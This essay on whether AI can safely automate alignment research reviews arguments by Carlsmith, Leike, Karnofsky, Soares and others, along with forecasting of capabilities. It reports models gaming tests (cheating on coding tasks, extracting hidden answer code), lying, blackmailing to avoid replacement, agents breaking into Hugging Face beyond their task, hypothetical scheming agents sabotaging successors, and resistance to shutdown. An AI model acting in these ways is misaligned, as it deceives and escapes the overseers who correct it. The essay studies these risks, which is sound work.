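In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sets a higher standard than Leike does. His "alignment MVP" is an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He compares building this AI first with a "humans-only path", in which people work out how to align a superintelligence without its help.

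An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research, so it would count as an alignment MVP, and weaker systems would probably qualify too. Building an alignment MVP therefore can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is much easier. He also worries that if AI takes over the work of making models more capable while alignment still depends on a small number of slow humans, the humans will probably fall behind.

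Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, adds the practical reason that alignment researchers could read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because it would be in their own field. He also argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level researcher could too. Carlsmith considers the possibility that people couldn't, in which case no amount of work at the level of top human experts would be enough.

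Neither argument shows that ordinary training will produce a trustworthy researcher. In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky thought that aligning "human-level-ish" systems might be easy or even unnecessary, but might also be fiendishly hard.

In Karnofsky's hopeful case, a model trained on human text probably learns the ordinary concept of doing what a supervisor is hoping for, and a little reinforcement learning might be enough to make it act on that concept. The model would also learn what it means to fool a supervisor, but a merely human-level system might find this hard to do if people ran basic checks. He thought the danger would be greater if developers rewarded only the outcome of a long task, because the model may learn to fake a good final score. If people approve each step, the model might still learn to tell them what they want to hear, but it has fewer opportunities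 to deceive them.

Karnofsky wrote when the leading models had undergone very little reinforcement learning, and he guessed correctly that this would change for the worse. Leike recalls that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests and that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. In early 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic.

By the end of that year Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been. In Anthropic's best measure of alignment, one AI model puts another in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third judges how the tested model behaves. On this measure the company's November models were much better aligned than its May models. A few additions to the training data had almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid being replaced. Leike thought that only a little of the improvement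 came from models recognising that they were being tested.

This is good evidence that developers can correct faults they know about, but their record with faults they haven't anticipated is worse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but otherwise went outside the scope of their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. He considers this kind of generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. An automated researcher's work would consist largely of situations that its training did not cover.

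Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10%, even if the safety field grew no further and had no surprising breakthroughs, but he did not claim that his hopeful case was likely to come true. He discussed three main objections: AI might pass human level too quickly, human-level ability might come with ambitious goals, and a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. But if each had a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be only about 22%.

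### Is research easier to check than to do?

The plan also assumes that people can check research more easily than they can produce it. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this is true of many tasks, including alignment research. Factoring is a clear example. If someone found the factors of RSA-2048, a laptop could check them almost instantly by multiplying them.

If checking is easy, a developer can generate many ideas and keep the best. In 2022 Leike asked what the best of a million alignment ideas from a future model would look like. The answer depends on how accurately reviewers can check them. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and reviewers accept 99% of the good ideas and 1% of the bad ones. From a million ideas they would accept 990 good ones and 9,990 bad ones, so about ten of every eleven accepted ideas would be bad. A second check of the same accuracy would leave about 980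 good ideas and 100 bad ones if its errors were independent of the first check's.

Leike replied to people who doubt that humans can judge alignment research by arguing that if humans can't recognise a good proposal, even with help from AI, they can't safely adopt one from a human either. Carlsmith points out that people rarely judge a colleague's work by the paper alone. They also know something about her, such as that she is honestly trying to get the right answer. They may not know this about a model, so its work needs closer inspection than an identical paper from a colleague.

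How hard this inspection is depends on the kind of research. In some projects, success is a number. For example, researchers study the supervision of superhuman models by having a weak model teach a stronger one. They measure the "performance gap recovered" as

(score after teaching − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score).

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, the strong model could reach 80%, and the teaching gets the strong model to 75%. The teaching has then closed 15 points of a 20-point gap, for a score of 0.75. An automated researcher can try one teaching method after another and see immediately which scores highest.

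Other alignment research is more like biology or physics. Someone has to interpret the experiments, but further experiments can usually test the interpretation's predictions. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this work, because people have a good record of judging such science. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as deciding whether an overall argument for a system's safety is sound. People can only think and argue about such questions, and often they never agree.

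Leike would therefore automate the experimental work first, then use it to find better ways to judge the conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. The order makes sense, but a method that works on questions with known answers may fail on questions without them. Leike admits that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress.

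### What could many copies achieve?

Supporters could run many copies of the automated researcher, so they don't need it to be a genius. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky considers a world with enough computers to run tens or hundreds of billions of human-level systems, which could do most of the world's thinking. In *Success without dignity*, he adds that growth in the number of such systems would be easier to handle than growth in the ability of each one.

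Karnofsky accepted that there might be only months between human-level-ish AI and something far more capable, but even that could be long enough for a lot of research. If the experiments could keep up, the copies might find a cheap alignment method that everyone could use, or produce a demonstration of danger clear enough to make governments act. They might also fix security holes quickly enough to contain even very capable systems. Any of these could be decisive, so alignment research wouldn't have to keep pace with the rest of AI research indefinitely.

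However, the parts of research that stay slow would limit the whole. If copies do a fraction f of the work and speed it up by a factor s, while the rest continues at its old pace, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If copies of the AI do 95% of the research 100 times faster than people would, research as a whole goes about 17 times faster. Even infinitely fast copies could not make it more than 20 times faster, because people would still be doing the remaining 5%, which might include deciding which results to believe. The copies would also use computing power that experiments need.

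Another limit is "research taste", an experienced researcher's sense of which ideas will work. Leike says that decisions requiring taste take up very little of his team's time, and that models could make up for weaker taste by trying many more ideas and repeating the most interesting results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) makes a similar suggestion after an experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked on a single alignment problem. This approach is plausible when experiments need little time and computing power and are easy to score. It would not help much with an experiment that takes months or uses a large share of a company's computers.

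### How each generation vouches for the next

The plan starts with a human-level researcher and ends with aligned superintelligence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the stages in between as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

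People first establish that Agent 0 is not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Copies of Agent 0 then work with people to align Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps to align and assess Agent 2, and so on. People do less of the work at each stage, until their role resembles that of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

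This has the form of a mathematical induction. To prove a statement for every whole number, a mathematician proves it for zero, then proves that if it holds for any number n, it also holds for n + 1. The corresponding claims here are:

- **Start:** Agent 0 is trustworthy.
- **Step:** If Agent N is trustworthy, then Agent N and the people working with it can make Agent N+1 trustworthy, and can tell whether they have succeeded.

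To be trustworthy, an agent must do more than avoid scheming, because an honest agent that did poor research could approve a dangerous successor by mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore require each assessment of an agent that will do alignment research to also cover whether people will be able to judge that agent's research well enough to assess its successor.

The step also requires new research for each pair of agents, whereas a mathematician proves an inductive step once for every n. Each step may be harder than the one before. Supporters hope that if the gap in ability stays small, Agent N will always be able to align Agent N+1. But smaller gaps mean more steps, and the risks add up as they do in a long chain of decomposed work. Even if each step independently had a 95% chance of success, ten in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time.

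Suppose Agent 3 is scheming and nobody notices. It could sabotage the research on Agent 4, or help produce an Agent 4 that shares its goals, then report that all is well. Agent 4 would do the same for Agent 5. From then on, the agents' assessments would be worthless, however small the capability gaps between successive agents. Only people could still discover the problem, and they would be checking less of the work at every stage.

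A step can also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. This is much less dangerous, since the developer knows about the failure and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned that, even if no agent is scheming, the research could contain mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then deploy a misaligned agent, believing it was safe.

Good behaviour at earlier stages may not show that a model can be trusted either. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, another of Clymer's posts, considers a model that decides to do six-month tasks safely and defect only when asked to create its successor. Its record would be perfect until it reached that task, the most important one. Clymer thinks developers might be able to detect such a thought, and that this is at least more tractable than predicting how a model will behave in completely unfamiliar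 conditions.

Carlsmith suggests several ways to make the chain less fragile. Developers could use models that don't plan towards long-term goals, since a model without such goals has little reason to scheme. They could also get better at detecting and preventing scheming. As a temporary measure, they could give a suspect model only work that people can check thoroughly, although Carlsmith finds this frightening and would first look for another plan, such as slowing development. He also distinguishes building an automated researcher from handing over to it. People can keep supervising an alignment MVP, and even a researcher far better than they are, for as long as their supervision makes the work safer.

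### What OpenAI and Anthropic now intend

OpenAI now aims to build an automated AI researcher, a broader goal than the alignment researcher it promised in 2023. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Altman, in an October 2025 livestream, set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. At the same event, Pachocki gave March 2028 as the date for the more advanced system, according to The Information.

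In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had reached the intern stage. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI kept the March 2028 date for the full researcher, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions.

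OpenAI wants this system to advance both AI in general and alignment, and says that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Pachocki writes that the company will build the researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself. He would use increasingly automated research to develop evidence that each more capable system is safe. This is close to the induction that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

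A good AI researcher is not necessarily a good alignment researcher. Bowkis and colleagues note that research on AI's abilities usually has measurable results, so researchers can train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely deploy a powerful model to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. A system that learned mainly from measurable successes could become excellent at making models more capable while remaining mediocre at judging whether they are safe.

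The overlap in skills is also a problem, as Leike had warned. A commentary on Pachocki's essay, also titled *An Alien Mind*, says that an automated alignment researcher and an AI that improves itself need very similar technology. Its author would prefer AI that was better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself, but thinks competition pushes companies the other way. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but prioritizes self-improvement and automated alignment research because they are more urgent.

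OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Pachocki thinks that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer, and that alignment may not progress sufficiently faster than capabilities.

Anthropic has described narrower projects on alignment. In April 2026 it said its experiment with nine copies of Claude did not mean that current models were general-purpose alignment scientists, and that human oversight remained essential. It expected the main difficulty to shift from generating ideas to checking that results are sound. In August, Anthropic said that automating the later stage of training, which corrects a model's misbehaviour, could soon become practical, and that it would study this further on models closer to its commercial ones. Leike had written in January that a human-level automated alignment researcher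 was "in sight" and would come from a series of small improvements to existing models.

A company that builds an automated researcher able to do both alignment and capabilities work will still have to decide how to divide its time. In 2023 OpenAI promised a specific amount of computing power to alignment, but it made no such promise for the 2028 target in its September 2026 post. If a company gave 5% of its automated researchers' time to alignment and the rest to making AI more capable, capabilities work would get nineteen times as much help as alignment.

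## The case against relying on human-level AI

Some critics expect the plan to fail even if a company gives all of its automated researchers' time to alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made much of their case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) and returned to it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die (*IABIED Book Review* quotes the thesis in full). It also criticizes developers who plan to hand the problem over to AI. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers who respect a problem don't say things like "We'll just have AI solve the ASI alignment problem for us" (ASI means artificial superintelligence).

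Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He doesn't rule out that ordinary science could also solve the problem, given a century and unlimited attempts. But he expects people to have far less time, and only one attempt at running a dangerously capable AI, because a failure could kill everyone.

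### Too weak or too dangerous

The critics' central argument is a dilemma. An AI that is too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to solve alignment, while one that could solve alignment would already have the goals and planning ability that make it dangerous. The argument has four premises, and critics add a fifth about timing:

| No. | Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
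| 1 | Only a powerful AI could do enough to prevent a catastrophe | Fact | A weak AI, or several weak measures together, turns out to be enough |
| 2 | An AI can't do the necessary research without planning, seeking resources and options, and rethinking its aims | Partly conceptual, because people disagree about which research is necessary | An AI does original alignment research with little sign of any of these |
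| 3 | Training instils those habits more easily than a dependable reluctance to do terrible things | Fact, with conceptual arguments in support | A model's restraint holds in situations very unlike its training |
| 4 | People can't check the AI's work well enough to catch its failures | Fact | Reviewers find the serious faults in research they couldn't have produced |
| 5 | A useful AI will exist only briefly before someone builds a dangerous one | Fact | AI spends years at a level where it helps a lot but can't do great harm |

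If the first four premises are true, no level of ability is both safe and sufficient. If the timing premise is true, the plan could fail even if such a level exists, because developers might not stay at that level long enough to use it.

### Why a weak system may not be enough

Building something harmless is easy. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is very safe but doesn't stop a less careful company from destroying the world six months later. He thinks about five other developers will be able to build a world-ending AI within two years of the first, so the first has to use its AI for a "pivotal" task, one that stops all the others.

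His usual example of a pivotal task is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how much power an AI would need. He thinks nobody has found a pivotal task that a weak AI could do safely because none exists. If a task were that easy, people could do it now without AI. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* adds that there is no obvious way to keep an AI capable of a pivotal task from using dangerous strategies, unless it values human survival for its own sake.

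A reader of Conjecture's 2023 proposal made a similar objection to cognitive emulation. A single CoEm working at human speed would achieve no more than a new employee. A thousand of them working a thousand times faster might achieve a great deal, but this would be a completely different system, and Conjecture had not explained how to align it.

Supporters can partly answer this with what Yudkowsky grants. If human scientists could solve alignment in a century, then human-level thinking is good enough, and the difficulty is getting enough of it in time. A million copies working at ten times human speed could match a century's work by a thousand researchers in under four days, although a line of thought that takes one person a century would still take each copy ten years. The copies also couldn't supply the unlimited attempts, because a mistake with a superintelligence would be dangerous however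 much thinking came before it. This leaves a weaker premise, that human-level AI may be able to find a solution but can't safely test it on a superintelligence.

Supporters also answer that a system might be superhuman at designing molecular machines but not at hacking or manipulation. Yudkowsky replies that the best methods for solving the problems people want an AI to solve also work on problems they don't want it to solve, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. The uneven abilities of today's models favour the supporters, but developers haven't shown that they can choose which abilities a powerful model lacks.

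Some of Yudkowsky's readers also thought he was too confident that no weak pivotal task exists. A long search that finds nothing is only moderate evidence that none exists. He looks for one decisive act, whereas supporters of these schemes mostly hope that many smaller improvements will add up.

### How research could lead to dangerous goals

In late 2022, Soares and Holden Karnofsky discussed at length why an AI might need dangerous goals to do good research. They worked together on the summary in Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

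They agree that a powerful AI is dangerous if it pursues "convergent instrumental subgoals" and doesn't reliably avoid obviously terrible actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. These subgoals, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, help with almost any other goal. Even an AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't fetch the coffee once it's switched off.

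They also agree that if developers push an AI to do ever more creative work and reward it mainly for results, it will probably become dangerous. It would learn to pursue instrumental goals, and to avoid terrible actions only when a supervisor might catch it.

To find out where they disagreed, Karnofsky proposed a much gentler way of training an AI. A developer builds a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and trains it to predict text until it can do the work of a top alignment researcher. About ten rounds of reinforcement learning then teach it to act exactly as one particular researcher, Alice, would. Both men think a completely faithful imitation of Alice would be safe. Karnofsky said that if this method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, the world might get lucky with similar methods. At 10% or less, he would think people needed a major breakthrough.

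Soares expects even this method to produce a dangerous AI. At first, the model learns simple regularities, for example that Alice says her favourite colour is blue, or that she examines one neuron in a network and then moves on to the next. These stop being enough when Alice has decoded every neuron and has to work out what they do together, which nobody has done before.

A model that knew only a researcher's habits would "amble around", perhaps by decoding the same neuron again. To predict what she does next, it has to think as she does. She asks what the project is for, looks for whatever is blocking it, and tries to put herself in a position to understand more. These ways of thinking are useful for almost any goal. The model will keep using them when it starts doing new research, and Soares says developers can't simply turn them off, because they are how it makes progress.

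Soares is especially worried about reflection. A researcher who asks herself what she is really trying to do may come back with a better plan, but she may also decide that she never cared about the original goal. Soares means that the AI would develop new concepts and ways of thinking, as people do when they research, and might end up wanting something that nobody intended. He doesn't mean that it would rewrite its own code, although he thinks developers might let it.

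A commenter on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* gave an example of this kind of thinking from his own research. He spent several weeks trying to prove a mathematical result, became convinced that it was false, and had to work out what to do instead. He thought that research needs such moments but that Soares exaggerates their importance. In his view, competent researchers drop wrong ideas fairly quickly and spend most of their effort finding right ones.

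Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, leaned towards Soares in a review of the exchange. She argued that even purely mental work involves planning how to think about a problem and reflecting on one's methods, and said that her own alignment research had led her to reflect a lot on her values. This is a good reason to expect a capable AI researcher to plan, but a weaker reason to expect it to be dangerous, because planning which proof to try next differs from planning to get more computers or avoid shutdown. The critics' case depends on the first kind of planning leading to the second, and Soares expects this mainly because both rely on the same general habits.

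Karnofsky thinks that an AI could do excellent alignment research while remaining "dumb in many ways" and not very reflective. As a test, he suggested that Soares should move towards this view if an AI trained by roughly the methods of 2023 still seems silly in important respects but becomes the main contributor to a paper that matches the weaker entries on a list of respected alignment work. The paper would have to show real engagement with the problem rather than a clever trick. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AI often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable in alignment.

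Soares agreed that there could be a clear signal of this kind, but he was less hopeful of getting one because he considers a lot of admired alignment work obviously hopeless. This makes the premise partly conceptual, since if an AI wrote an impressive paper without any sign of dangerous planning, Soares could say that it wasn't the kind of research he meant. He might be right, but evidence can test his claim only if both sides agree in advance on what would count.

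### Why good behaviour may not carry over

An AI with instrumental goals could still be safe if it reliably refused to do terrible things. Soares thinks such refusal is much harder to learn than the pursuit of instrumental goals. Models' training text is full of people making plans and getting around obstacles, but it has far fewer examples of what decent people would refuse to do in very strange situations.

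Ordinary good behaviour also reveals little about its cause. Alice doesn't murder strangers for their money, but neither would someone who secretly wanted to conquer the world, because that would be a stupid way to do it. A model could therefore predict Alice's everyday behaviour quite well while being completely wrong about her values. The mistake would matter only when the model had an opportunity that Alice never had.

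Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects an AI's false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, but may not correct its goals, because an AI with the wrong goals may still behave well in every training situation. He concludes that an AI's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become general, its alignment doesn't keep up, and many of the properties that had made it safe no longer hold.

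Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people never adopted this as their goal, and once they were clever enough, they invented contraception. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that most people still want children, and usually their own. On this reading, evolution's "training" carried over fairly well to the modern world. Human evolution is only one example, and it differs greatly from training a neural network, so it doesn't give strong support to either side.

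There is also a conceptual argument that a capable AI will resist being corrigible. Avoiding shutdown helps with nearly every goal, so Yudkowsky compares teaching an AI to accept shutdown with teaching it arithmetic in which 222 + 222 equals 555. The AI might give that answer in training, but the exception conflicts with everything else it knows, and it would probably drop the exception when it faced new problems. MIRI looked for a mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause its own shutdown, and didn't find one. This shows that the problem is hard, though it may still have a solution.

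Karnofsky answers that, to be safe, an AI only has to avoid doing egregiously awful things, which a realistic amount of training might achieve. It doesn't have to share all human values or want a wonderful future. Some supporters also propose getting useful work from AI that they don't trust, by restricting what it can do and watching it closely.

Soares was about 85% confident in his side of the argument. Karnofsky thought that someone who had studied the question much more closely might justifiably reach 70%, but he was not convinced that Soares had thought about it as well as Soares believed. When Karnofsky asked where the confidence came from, Soares described a game he played against himself. One player proposes a way for the AI to go wrong after training, the other names training data that would have prevented it, and they continue until one of them has to propose something far-fetched.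 Soares always expected the first player to win, and he suspected this was a frustrating answer.

Soares's 85% figure is open to criticism because nobody else can check it. The company Mechanize makes a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accusing it of relying on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* reproduces the charge. The charge is fair when applied to Soares's figure, but not to the premise itself, which developers can test by putting models in unfamiliar situations. The break-in at Hugging Face was an unplanned test of this kind, and OpenAI's agents followed only part of their training.

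### The ignorant client

Even if the AI is safe and willing to help, people still have to ask for the right thing and recognise it when they get it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this would be the main obstacle. He begins *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain why he can't, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

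Wentworth says that if people hand alignment research over to AI, they will be the client. He imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. The model answers by predicting what text would usually follow such a question. A colleague looks inside the model and confirms that it is doing only this, and their boss decides to trust the answer because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Nobody notices that the answer does not depend on whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this one.

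When developers train a model, they reward the research that looks best to them, so if they can't tell good alignment research from bad, they may reward the wrong kind. Similarly, a client who doesn't understand a subject can't reliably choose an expert in it. Trial and error won't fix this, because developers have to notice a failure before they can correct it.

Better tools would help somewhat. Wentworth recalls an aeroplane with identical levers for the flaps and landing gear side by side, so pilots kept retracting the wheels as they landed. Designers fixed this by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But they had to know about the mistake before they could prevent it, and a designer who doesn't understand alignment won't know which mistakes to prevent.

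Critics of Wentworth's argument think it proves too much, because people successfully pay others to do work they couldn't do themselves, and most white-collar jobs depend on this. Kosoy, like Leike, thinks checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would be no more convincing than someone with a wrong answer, and she doesn't think the world is like that. People could also judge an AI's proposals as they judge human ones, for example by entering them in a research competition.

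However, Kosoy thinks this works only for cautious developers. A reckless company could ask its own AI for advice, receive a reckless plan and follow it. Cautious developers could train an AI to explain its ideas clearly on questions with known answers, but they couldn't be sure its explanations would stay honest on alignment, where they don't know the answers.

Wentworth's premise is an empirical claim, and his own advice suggests that it can be true to a greater or lesser degree. He tells people who hope to outsource alignment to learn as much about it as they can, because a client who understands a little more will catch a few more mistakes. This is a good argument for training human alignment researchers now, but it doesn't show that they will understand too little when they need to outsource the work.

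### The short gap

Even if AI can be both useful and safe, it might not stay that way for long. One reader of Conjecture's proposal argued that the gap between an AI that helps a lot with alignment and one that is very dangerous is probably small, and that a slower design such as cognitive emulation is very unlikely to reach the useful level first. Developers would then have to choose between using the ordinary AI that got there first and waiting for cognitive emulation to catch up. The reader expected ordinary AI to become dangerous before that happened.

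For example, suppose ordinary models become really useful for alignment research one year before they become dangerous, and a CoEm becomes useful three years after ordinary models do. The CoEm would then arrive two years after the danger. The reader still thought cognitive emulation might be the least bad idea available.

Other critics expect AI companies to go straight past any level of ability that is both safe and useful, because they are competing to build more capable systems and have no precise way to stop there. How long AI stays at such a level depends on how fast its abilities rise, which researchers can measure. But they can't measure the period itself until it has begun, and by then it may be too late to change the plan.

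Karnofsky expects AI to advance explosively fast by any normal standard, but not quite overnight. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to happen overnight. Carlsmith points out that the difficulty of judging AI's work will also slow the automation of capabilities research, and that companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve this problem. Alignment researchers could then use the same solutions. He admits that these might come too late, after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay added that capabilities research may be easier to automate, because capabilities researchers can recover from almost any failure and alignment researchers may not be able to.

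Partial progress could lengthen the gap. *AI for AI safety* suggests using AI to improve the world's cybersecurity, which would make it much harder for a rogue AI to copy itself onto other computers or take over computing power. AI could do this work without solving alignment or understanding its own motives, and people already know how to check much of it. Better security wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky would point out, but it could give researchers more time, which is one of the two things he says they lack.

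The short gap is a much bigger problem for cognitive emulation and brain emulation than for automated alignment researchers built from ordinary language models. Those models will probably become useful first, so their developers need only enough time to do the research. Conjecture would also need someone to hold back ordinary AI until its own system was ready.

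## Can an AI system be kept at human level?

All these plans need AI to stay for a while at a level where it is useful and people can still control it. Mateusz has given the best account so far of how a developer might build in such a limit. His "Bounded AI" may be far better than people at its job, provided that its effects stay within a chosen area of work and obey certain constraints there. He contrasts it with unbounded AI, for which nobody can justify an upper limit that would rule out a catastrophe.

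### How a bound might work

Mateusz would have developers specify how large a system's effects could get and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside its area of work and outside. For his laboratory assistant, which looks for new drugs, the specification might look like this:

| | Limits on the effects | Ways to interrupt them |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | The assistant searches mainly among drugs similar to ones that people have already tested | A trusted person, or an automatic check that uses no AI, approves each experiment before it starts |
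| Outside the laboratory | The assistant knows little about persuasion and can't copy itself to other computers | Long trials on animals and people come before general use of the drug |

The system counts as bounded if people can infer from these entries that using it won't cause unacceptable damage. If the developer is unsure how large the effects could get, people need to be surer that they can stop them. The limits should be tightest outside the laboratory, where the developer has least control. An assistant that starts the wrong reaction might wreck equipment, which the laboratory can replace. An assistant that searches too hard for high test scores could do much worse harm by producing a drug that begins to harm people ten years after they take it.

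Mateusz thinks such systems are technically feasible, partly because some already exist. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely useful to biologists and won't cause an existential catastrophe by itself. He also points out that in early 2025 OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses, so a system with broad knowledge doesn't automatically have every other ability.

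AlphaFold is good evidence for narrow tools, but the plans for human-level AI need something more like a colleague. Mateusz calls an area of work high-risk if the abilities that make a system useful there are hard to separate from those that would make it dangerous. His examples include medical research and using AI to solve problems that people can't solve alone. Automated alignment research would clearly be high-risk in this sense.

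A bound also has to cover everything a developer connects to the model. Extra software can add abilities, such as keeping notes and using tools, and monitoring can remove some. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with the standard software and 99.9% with a special adapter. A developer who had tested the model only with the standard software would have badly underestimated what it could do with the adapter.

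### Predicting what a system will be able to do

Conjecture could build a CoEm that people understand completely and still not know what it would become. *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* compares this with fully understanding the brain of a two-year-old. Neuroscientists could then say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what she will be able to do at 30.

One of the three questioners, Charlotte, doubted that readable systems have any advantage here. She regards people and advanced AIs as universal computers, which can in principle carry out any computation, so the practical question is whether a system can do a task in reasonable time with few enough errors. She thought predicting how errors fall with experience was about as hard for systems people can read as for those they can't.

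The comparison with a child is strongest for systems that keep learning. Unlike a child, a model can be stopped from learning if the developer keeps its weights fixed. But a fixed model can still gain abilities if it saves its work, as Voyager did by adding programs to its library. An AI system that never learned would also be poor at research, since most of the job is finding things out and building on them. The developer would have to decide how much learning to allow, and then predict its results.

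Developers also have to predict the abilities of models they haven't trained yet. The most widely used tool for this is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later measurements suggest faster growth. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and other recent estimates are closer to four months.

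The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

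An error of a factor of 2.3 is serious for a developer who wants to stop at a certain level. If horizons double every four months, a developer who stopped when the best estimate reached the chosen limit might have passed it nearly five months earlier. They could leave a safety margin, but they would then have to give up the most useful part of the range.

The trend could also change. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that AI abilities were improving roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and says the team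 had not expected a substantial acceleration.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. But even a moderate acceleration would make past trends a poor guide to when a model will cross a limit. People outside Anthropic would find this even harder to predict, because the acceleration is clear only when the analysis includes models the company hasn't released.

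Testing each finished model avoids the need for a forecast, but tests are better at finding abilities than at ruling them out. A model that passes a test can do the task, but a model that fails may also be able to do it. The testers may have given it the wrong instructions or too little time, or it may have failed on purpose.

Cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat. It detected these more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting this as a failure makes sense when measuring programming skill, but it makes the model look safer than it is if the aim is to limit what a system can do against its developer's wishes, because breaking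 into the test is one of the abilities that matter most for that purpose.

### A level that is different for every task

Even a perfect measurement of one ability would leave the developer with many others. A time horizon sounds like a limit, as if a model with a two-hour horizon could do two-hour tasks and nothing longer. In fact its success falls off gradually. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

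p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's first measurement of GPT-5 gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. A curve through both points has a b of about 0.81 and gives these chances of success:

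| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
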